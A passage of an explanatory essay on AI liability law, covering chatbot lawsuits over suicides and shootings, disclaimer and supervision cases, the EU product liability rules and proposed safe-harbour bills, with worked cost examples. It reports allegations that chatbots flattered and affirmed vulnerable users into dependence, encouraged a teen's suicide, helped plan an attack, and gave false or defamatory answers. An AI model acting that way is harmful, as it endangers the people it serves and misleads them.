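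In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. A missing age check would count as a defect under this distinction, but a character's gloomy opinion would not. A warm, flattering style that keeps a lonely teenager talking is harder to classify because it is both a design choice and a way of speaking.

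Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the chatbot did or whether it caused the death. A jury won't decide those questions either, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the settlement (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

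The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues against strict liability for AI because it could discourage systems that do far more good than harm. Courts see the person who was injured but not the people the same system helped. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every injury, but it is weaker against the usual design-defect claim, in which the court weighs a design's risks against its benefits before finding the company liable.

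### Lawsuits over chatbots

As of early December 2026, none of the main lawsuits over deaths and violence linked to chatbots had reached a verdict. The nearest comparison is a social media case. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child, and assigned 70% of the blame to Meta. The verdict shows jurors will sometimes hold technology companies responsible for psychological harm, but the case did not involve a chatbot.

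| Dispute | Main allegation | Main defence | Rulings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT suits in San Francisco, including *Raine* | A badly designed chatbot reinforced users' harmful thoughts | It is a service, it directed users to help, and they misused it | None on liability |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI misled the public about safety | It has built strong protections for young people | None on liability |
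| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped the gunman plan | OpenAI could not have known and had no duty to warn | None on liability |
| *Garcia* | A chatbot encouraged a boy to take his own life | Its output is protected speech | Most claims survived an early challenge, then the parties settled |

The San Francisco cases have moved slowly. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in February to coordinate twelve suits from around California so that one judge could handle their shared questions. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. By December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News.

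In a memorandum supporting the request for coordination, several families allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. They say its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner and tendency to affirm users' feelings made people psychologically dependent on it. The Raines also claim ChatGPT replaced their son's family and friends. OpenAI disputes the cause of his death and points to his earlier problems. In its answer, quoted in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026), OpenAI adds that the guardrails repeatedly blocked answers to his questions about self-harm and directed him to other people or crisis services more than 100 times.

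If those figures are right, the referrals are evidence of care, because the safeguard detected a danger and responded. The parents can also cite them, because a system that detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation may have needed a different response, such as alerting a person. The number of referrals cannot show whether the response was adequate, just as the number of safety measures could not show how well the clinic protected its patient. A jury would need to know what the chatbot said between referrals, and whether OpenAI had evidence that referrals work on someone who has already ignored many.

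OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. It argued that Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT contributed to the harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company noted that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm or treating the output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Carrier Management that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

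The terms could help OpenAI as a contract or as evidence of misuse. They look weak as a contract here because California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs can cancel them. California courts also generally don't let a contractual disclaimer defeat a strict product liability claim for personal injury.

Misuse is a more promising defence, because a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused entirely by misuse it could not have foreseen, and a jury can reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault. But OpenAI's terms ban questions about self-harm, which suggests that the company foresaw them. The ban also does little to prevent such questions unless the software enforces it, and a suicidal teenager is unlikely to read the terms first. The defence would be stronger if a user had deliberately bypassed a working safeguard after a clear warning.

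Courts can act before a case reaches a jury. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault, but it gave her information that a safety policy would not have provided.

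### Shootings and the duty to warn

Suits over shootings raise a further problem, because the victims never used the chatbot. American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. An important exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient has threatened.

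The widow of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to give a warning that could have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replies that the constitutional protection of speech does not cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

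Calvert thinks the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If courts agree, most negligence claims over a chatbot's words would fail unless the words met the strict test for inciting violence. Judge Conway said in *Garcia* that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that early stage, so the question remains open.

OpenAI can less easily claim that it could not have known of the danger before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that seven lawsuits accuse the company of negligence because it had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. The families could compare OpenAI to the therapist in *Tarasoff*, who also knew of a specific danger. The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient personally, while an AI company has to judge a vast number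 of conversations and would report some innocent people.

If a court accepted the families' argument, monitoring would expose OpenAI to liability that a company with no monitoring might avoid. But choosing not to monitor for a foreseeable danger may itself be negligent. A sensible rule would probably require companies to respond reasonably to what their monitoring finds, without requiring them to call the police about every flagged account.

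### When the safety claim is the alleged wrong

State governments can sue over misleading statements without tying the case to one person's injury. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents.

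The states allege that OpenAI built a façade of safety. Their examples include its nonprofit status, an unkept promise of computing power for safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also say that some guardrails are easy to get around. According to Bernard and Hendrix, OpenAI says it has strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

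Florida had brought a similar case in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by citing OpenAI's web page about parental controls and follows it with "Not so." Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

In these suits, the states come close to accusing OpenAI of safety-washing. A published safety promise may help a company show care in a negligence case, but in a deception case the promise is the alleged wrong, and OpenAI would have to show that it was accurate. Because an imperfect filter is not deceptive in itself, the states will need to compare what the company told parents with what it knew about the filter's failures.

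### Disclaimers and supervision in decided cases

Courts and tribunals have decided several cases in which a company relied on a disclaimer or a human supervisor. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a customer whose grandmother had died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the policy on another page of its website did not allow this. Air Canada argued that he should have checked that page, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

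The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to many companies that place correct information where a customer is unlikely to look.

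OpenAI had more success with its warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, it generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for the company in May 2025, without a trial. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, describes the case as the first of its kind against an AI developer.

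In Walters v. OpenAI, a journalist received a false story about Walters from ChatGPT. He had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he soon confirmed that the story was false. Judge Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact. She also found that Walters had suffered no damage and that there was no evidence of negligence by OpenAI, given its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. The disclaimer helped OpenAI because defamation depends on what the reader believes. It would give a developer much less protection if a patient believed a chatbot's advice and stayed at home instead of seeking care.

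*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned human supervision. In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver was responsible because it told drivers to stay attentive. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

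In August 2025, a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The driver's carelessness did not excuse Tesla, which could have foreseen it. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may still change.

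### Who pays when several parties are at fault

Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. Under that rule, a victim can collect the whole amount from any one of the parties at fault, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares from them. The rule matters most when one party cannot pay.

Suppose a jury awards the clinic's patient $600,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. It puts 70% of the fault on the clinic and 30% on the developer. The clinic has no money or insurance.

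| Rule | What the developer pays | What the patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | 30% of $1 million = $300,000 | $700,000 |
| California's usual rule in negligence cases | All $600,000 of the financial losses and 30% of $400,000 = $720,000 | $280,000 |
| Full joint and several liability | $1 million | Nothing |

Joint and several liability protects the victim, but a developer may reasonably object to paying for harm caused by a nurse's impossible workload. Dividing the loss by fault is fairer between the companies and gives each a reason to fix what it controls, but it makes the victim bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which covers matters such as jobs, loans and housing, divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault for the violation. A court will need evidence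 from both companies to work out their shares, so a developer that keeps good test records may more easily show that the deployer misused its system.

Companies also divide the loss in advance by contract. The developer's licence might contain an indemnity, a promise by the clinic to repay whatever the developer has to pay patients. The patient did not sign the licence, so the indemnity cannot reduce her claim against the developer. It can still affect her safety, because a developer that expects the clinic to repay every claim has less reason to improve the model, even though it may be the only company that can. If the clinic is bankrupt, the promise is worth little and the developer bears the loss.

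Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as well as blaming the AI itself, as some mock jurors did. The defendant is not automatically liable, and may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

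### The European Union's new product rules

EU legislation has settled several questions that American courts are still considering. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

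Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person must prove only a defect, damage and a causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data.

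Suppose the clinic is in an EU country and licenses its chatbot in 2027. The patient probably cannot find out how the developer tested the model. Under the directive, she can proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and the conversation.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets.
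3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also does so if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the evidence is still too technical for her to prove the case without excessive difficulty, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

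The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but may be unable to do so if it kept no test records. Thorough, honest records give it evidence to disclose and to use in its defense. This reverses some of the advantage that ignorance can give an American defendant.

The manufacturer also has several defences. It can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, unless the defect comes from its own software update or its failure to supply a necessary security update. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although individual countries may remove this defence. The injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation, but the directive does not allow manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability by contract. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is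 liable for all of it.

One uncertainty resembles the dispute in *Garcia*. According to the directive's introductory text, information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the older rules, a reader was injured after following a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue the same about a chatbot's medical answer. The patient could reply that the chatbot's software produced the advice, whereas the newspaper only carried it. Her argument seems stronger, but European courts have not yet decided this.

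The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers. A clinic counts as one if it sells the chatbot under its own name or substantially modifies it, but not if it just uses the chatbot badly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A patient who blames the clinic for giving its nurse too little time must therefore rely on her country's negligence law, without the presumptions the proposal would have introduced.

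## Legal protection in exchange for safety documents

Several American bills would free AI developers from some lawsuits, or make those lawsuits harder to win, if the developers document their safety work or have it certified. Lawyers call this kind of rule a safe harbour, meaning that it protects a company from liability or penalties if the company meets stated conditions. Its effect on safety depends on what those conditions require.

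### What the Illinois bill required

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois Senate in February 2026. The bill would have freed developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A critical harm had to involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

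The clinic's patient would therefore have kept all her claims, since the bill removed claims only from the victims of disasters. Oddly, if a careless developer's model helped someone make a chemical weapon, the developer could owe compensation to every victim if 99 people were seriously injured, but to none of them if 100 were.

The developer had to meet three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
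2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a developer that was merely careless would have kept its protection.

The developer writes the protocol itself, and no agency approves it. The protocol has to cover seven topics, including tests, danger thresholds, cybersecurity and monitoring, but a "high-level summary" of each is enough, and the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, the developer must state whether and how it will use outside experts, so it could comply by stating that it won't. It must also give examples of what it "may" do when a model reaches a danger threshold, but it doesn't have to commit to doing any of them.

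The protection depends only on what the developer did "before releasing the model", although the protocol has to describe how the developer will watch for critical harm after release. Read literally, the bill would still protect a developer that published a monitoring plan, released the model and then canceled the monitoring, unless a court found this reckless.

The transparency report names the model and summarises the test results and the developer's response to any risks. The developer may make "appropriate redactions" to both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. But the bill does not require the developer to explain a redaction or show the redacted text to a regulator.

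A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify in other ways. It could agree to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice for general-purpose models. Or it could agree to let a federal agency evaluate its models and let the government publish information about those already released. The models would not have to perform well in the evaluation, but the developer would have to certify the agreement to the state's attorney general, and a misleading certification would break the law.

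Following another state's substantially similar rules would also have been enough. A developer could have skipped both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

### OpenAI's support and retreat

Cunningham presented the bill at a hearing in April. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

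Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an overstatement, because developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for harms caused recklessly. But two law professors interviewed by Munis were nearly as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that a company engaged in a highly dangerous activity is typically liable whatever its state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

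In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the safe harbour. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes her explanation that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She wrote that some people had taken OpenAI's silence about the liability provision as an endorsement.

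The bill's text makes this hard to accept, because developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted the protection. Without the safe harbour, the bill would have required almost nothing of them.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill requiring outside audits of developers' safety frameworks, which became law in July. SB 3444 did not get past committee. The legislative record in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill's deadline moved three times before it returned to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote by the full Senate.

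### Other proposed safe harbours

A federal bill would require more disclosure and cover more ordinary accidents. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), known as the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their AI makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape its answers. The developer must also tell professionals about known ways the product fails.

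The RISE Act is stricter than SB 3444 about redactions. A developer may hide only trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It also has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new failure. If it misses the deadline and someone is hurt as a result, it loses its immunity. The Act does not protect reckless developers. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* lists the bill as still in committee.

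Under this bill, if a court decided that the nurse was using the chatbot as a professional, the developer could be immune and the clinic's patient could sue only the clinic or the nurse. If the nurse had only three minutes and a misleading summary, the bill would come close to making her a moral crumple zone.

The first version of California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity to developers whose AI had a certificate from a private body designated by the attorney general, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025 legislators had weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, as described in California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version, on "independent verification organizations",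 became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who checks before release | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444, main route | Publish its own protocol and report, and follow the protocol until release | Nobody outside the company | No liability for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless |
| RISE Act | Publish a model card, a specification and known failures, and keep them current | Nobody outside the company | No liability for errors in professional use, unless reckless or wilful |
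| SB 813, March 2025 | Obtain a certificate | A private body | Immunity |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Obtain a certificate | A private body | A presumption of reasonable care |

Connecticut's legislature has passed a similar scheme as a pilot. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the idea, says that the state will approve up to five organisations to verify AI models and that verified companies will get "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits.

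### What each rule would lead a company to buy

A simple calculation shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that seriously injures 100 people and causes $500 million in losses. The developer can cut that chance to 0.5% by buying a $4 million safeguard.

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 2% × $500 million = $10 million. With it, the expected loss is 0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million, and the safeguard's $4 million price brings the total to $6.5 million. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will therefore buy the safeguard.

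Now suppose that a safety document costing $0.5 million removes all liability. The developer will buy only the document, because adding the safeguard would raise its spending to $4.5 million. The attack is as likely as before, so the total expected cost, including the victims' losses, is $10.5 million. That is $0.5 million more than if the developer had done nothing, because of the cost of the document.

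| Rule | What the developer buys | Its own expected cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | The safeguard | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
| The document alone removes liability | The document | $0.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Protection requires the document and the safeguard | Both | $4.5 million | $7 million |
| Full liability, but the developer has only $100 million | Nothing | $2 million | $10 million |

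Under the third rule, the developer buys both because $4.5 million is less than the $6.5 million it would otherwise expect to pay. The public gets the safeguard, but the developer does not compensate the victims of any remaining attack. Their expected loss is $2.5 million.

SB 3444 falls between the second and third rules because of its exception for recklessness. If a developer had worked out the 2% figure and still refused to spend $4 million, a jury might well call that reckless. A developer that had never made the estimate would be safer in court. The exception could therefore discourage companies from studying a danger closely, and the protocol would not necessarily make them do so, because they choose their own tests.

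The model leaves out several other reasons to buy the safeguard. After a disaster, the developer would lose customers, staff and perhaps its licence to operate in some countries. If these losses exceeded about $267 million, the safeguard would pay for itself even with complete immunity, since 1.5% of $267 million is $4 million. Hospitals or banks that use the developer's AI might remain liable themselves and require the safeguard in their contracts. Writing the document might also reveal a danger the developer had missed, as a good safety case can.

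Other omissions make liability look more effective than it is. Nobody knows the chance of a new kind of attack to within a percentage point, and a company that wants to release its model may persuade itself that the chance is 0.2% instead of 2%. At 0.2%, even a safeguard that eliminated the risk would save only $1 million in expected liability. Some victims would also fail to prove that the model contributed to their injuries.

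### Companies that cannot pay

The last row of the table describes a company that goes bankrupt if the attack happens. It can lose only the $100 million it has, so its expected loss is $2 million without the safeguard and $0.5 million with it. Spending $4 million to save $1.5 million makes no sense for the company, even though the safeguard would save $7.5 million for everyone combined.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what a court orders. Such companies take too little care and engage in too much risky activity, because other people bear part of the cost.

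Shavell found that negligence rules can work for somewhat poorer companies than strict liability can. In the example, a strictly liable company buys the safeguard only if it has more than about $267 million to lose. Under a negligence rule, buying the safeguard removes the company's entire 2% risk of liability, so it does so if it has more than $200 million to lose. A safe harbour that requires the safeguard works much like a negligence rule with the standard written down in advance, but the extra cost of the document raises the threshold to $225 million.

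Below that level, even a well-designed safe harbour fails. A company with $100 million, for example, won't spend $4.5 million to avoid an expected cost of $2 million.

Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, shows how quickly a company's ability to pay can change. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that investors valued the company at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In 2024 its founders and dozens of other employees left for Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and planned to sell itself under court supervision.

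The company had other problems besides the lawsuits, so liability may not have caused its bankruptcy. But the bankruptcy shows that a developer may be rich when it decides how much to spend on safety and poor when injured people's claims come due. People with unpaid injury claims are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property. It can help to sue a second defendant, as Garcia did by including Google in her case.

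Even a rich developer could not pay for the largest harms. A million deaths valued at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion. Beyond some point, a safe harbour takes little compensation away from victims, because there was never enough money to compensate them, but it also gives the developer less reason to prevent the disaster.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained another problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In many jobs, an employer can measure only some of the tasks. If the employer pays more for those tasks, and they compete with the others for the same time, workers will neglect the others. Teachers who earn bonuses for test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can work better than a bonus when an important part of the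 job is hard to measure.

A safe harbour based on documents gives developers a very large financial incentive to write them. Suppose a developer's safety team can spend next month either preparing a protocol that will satisfy a court or investigating a strange result in its latest tests. Because the protocol would protect the company from a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars and the investigation may find nothing, even a manager who cares about safety might choose the protocol.

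But the two tasks don't always compete, because the team has to investigate the strange result to write a serious hazard log. Rewarding the log would therefore also encourage the investigation, provided someone outside the team can tell a serious log from a superficial one.

HB 628, a bill in the Ohio General Assembly, is meant to reward results instead. An organisation that wants to verify AI systems would have to propose outcome measures that are "reasonable proxies" for an acceptable level of risk, along with baselines, targets and data sources. Citizen Portal reports from a hearing that a draft would give developers who complete the process a rebuttable presumption in court. A verifier could count actual errors for common harms, such as wrong medical advice, but for an attack that has never happened it would have to count something else, such as refused requests. A developer could again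 raise that score without reducing the danger.

### When a safe harbour could improve safety

One argument for safe harbours is legal certainty. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis's office, argues that a patchwork of state rules exposes developers to unpredictable liability and discourages investment in AI for professionals. Certainty can also improve safety directly. A developer that doesn't know which precautions a jury will expect may spend its money on those that look best in court. With a clear standard, it would know which precautions to take. SB 3444 would have made developers more certain that they were not liable, but it did not specify how much care they should take.

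A better argument for legal protection is that it could encourage candour. Internal tests can count against a company in court, as Ford's did, and protecting companies that look for problems and report them would make such tests less risky to run. The RISE Act partly does this by letting a developer that discovers a serious failure keep its immunity if it discloses the failure within 30 days. But a developer that never looks for failures also keeps its immunity, unless a court considers its ignorance reckless.

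In *NTIA's Liability Rules and Standards (2024)*, a US government agency suggested examining a safe harbour that might also lead companies to share more information about failures with each other. Some commenters doubted that AI companies should get protection from liability for harm. More of them supported protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. One commenter, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to avoid liability.

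Under a long-standing safe harbour in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing. An AI law could similarly prevent a company's report of a near miss from being used in court while letting an injured person prove her case with other evidence.

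If legislators do want to limit liability for harm itself, the calculation suggests that they should require the developer to operate the safeguard, provide test results showing that it works, and have someone independent check those results. It also suggests that the protection should last only while the safeguard remains in operation, and end if the developer learns that it has failed and does nothing.

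A presumption is also safer than immunity. Suppose courts never find a developer careless if it has the $4 million safeguard, and a developer without it can still obtain a certificate. If victims rebut the presumption in 70% of cases, a developer that skips the safeguard pays 70% × $10 million = $7 million on average. This is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer still buys it. The incentive disappears only when victims succeed in fewer than 40% of cases. Victims will need access to the developer's records to succeed more often than that, which is a reason to combine any presumption with a duty to disclose evidence.

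### Strict liability and Weil's proposal

Under strict liability, no document or certificate releases the developer from paying. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a federal proposal that would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. If both the developer and the deployer contributed to the harm, either could have to pay the full damages. Courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

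Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a product. Suppose the model in the example would earn $6 million before any spending on safety or compensation. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $6.5 million, so it would not release the model. Under a safe harbour that required the safeguard, it would pay $4.5 million, release the model and make $1.5 million, while other people bore an expected loss of $2.5 million.

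That favours strict liability if nobody else gains from the model. But if users gained $5 million more than they paid, strict liability would prevent a release that was worthwhile for society. The objection that courts see the injured but not the people a system helped is strongest in cases like this, where a developer cannot charge for most of the good its product does.

Weil, a critic of SB 3444, has tried to adapt strict liability to disasters too large for anyone to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a system could have caused a catastrophe, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. The extra payment would reflect the danger the developer imposed on everyone, most of which, luckily, did not lead to harm.

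Suppose a fault in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $20 million. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million, but no company could pay $10 trillion, so ordinary liability gives the developer little reason to prevent it. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer can expect to pay 10% × $1 billion = $100 million in punitive damages. That equals the expected loss from the catastrophe, so the developer has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the fault.

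The proposal works only if a smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, because otherwise the developer never pays. A developer might also prevent or hide small accidents without fixing the underlying fault, and a court that did not notice would set damages too low. Estimating a 1 in 100,000 chance is far beyond what courts usually do, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large.

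American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In this example they are 50 times the compensation. A developer with $100 million also could not pay either $1 billion or $10 trillion, so Weil would require developers to carry insurance as well.

### When insurers reduce risk

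Insurance can restore the incentive for a company that cannot pay for the full loss. Suppose the law requires the developer with $100 million to insure against the full $500 million loss. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $10 million without the safeguard and $2.5 million with it. The $4 million safeguard reduces the premium by $7.5 million, so the developer buys it.

The developer would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because without it the developer expects to lose only $2 million, and the rest of the loss falls on other people. Shavell made the same general point about companies with few assets.

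Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company that no longer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, leave companies to pay part of each loss, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or reject claims from those that broke the terms of the policy. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter regulation.

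Critics of insurance can also point to cases where insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

Trout concludes that insurance has much less potential to improve safety where customers already punish companies for bad products. Insurance can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because markets do little to discipline companies for such risks and people tend to underestimate them. Trout finds these conditions in the frontier AI industry, along with a race for market share and considerable overconfidence, but does not expect suitable insurance to emerge on its own. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may benefit from wider use of AI insurance but did not fund the research.

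The recommended law would require only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. It would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, because the risk would stay within the same company. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to ask about their safeguards.

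An insurer, like a court, has to judge safety from the outside, but it loses money if it relies on a worthless document. If it charged the developer $2.5 million because it believed a safeguard worked when it did not, it would lose an average of $7.5 million a year, assuming the 2% chance is annual. It might not discover the mistake for a long time, because an event with a 2% annual chance happens about once in fifty years. Until then the policy would look profitable, so the insurer would have to test the safeguard itself instead of waiting for claims.

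## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

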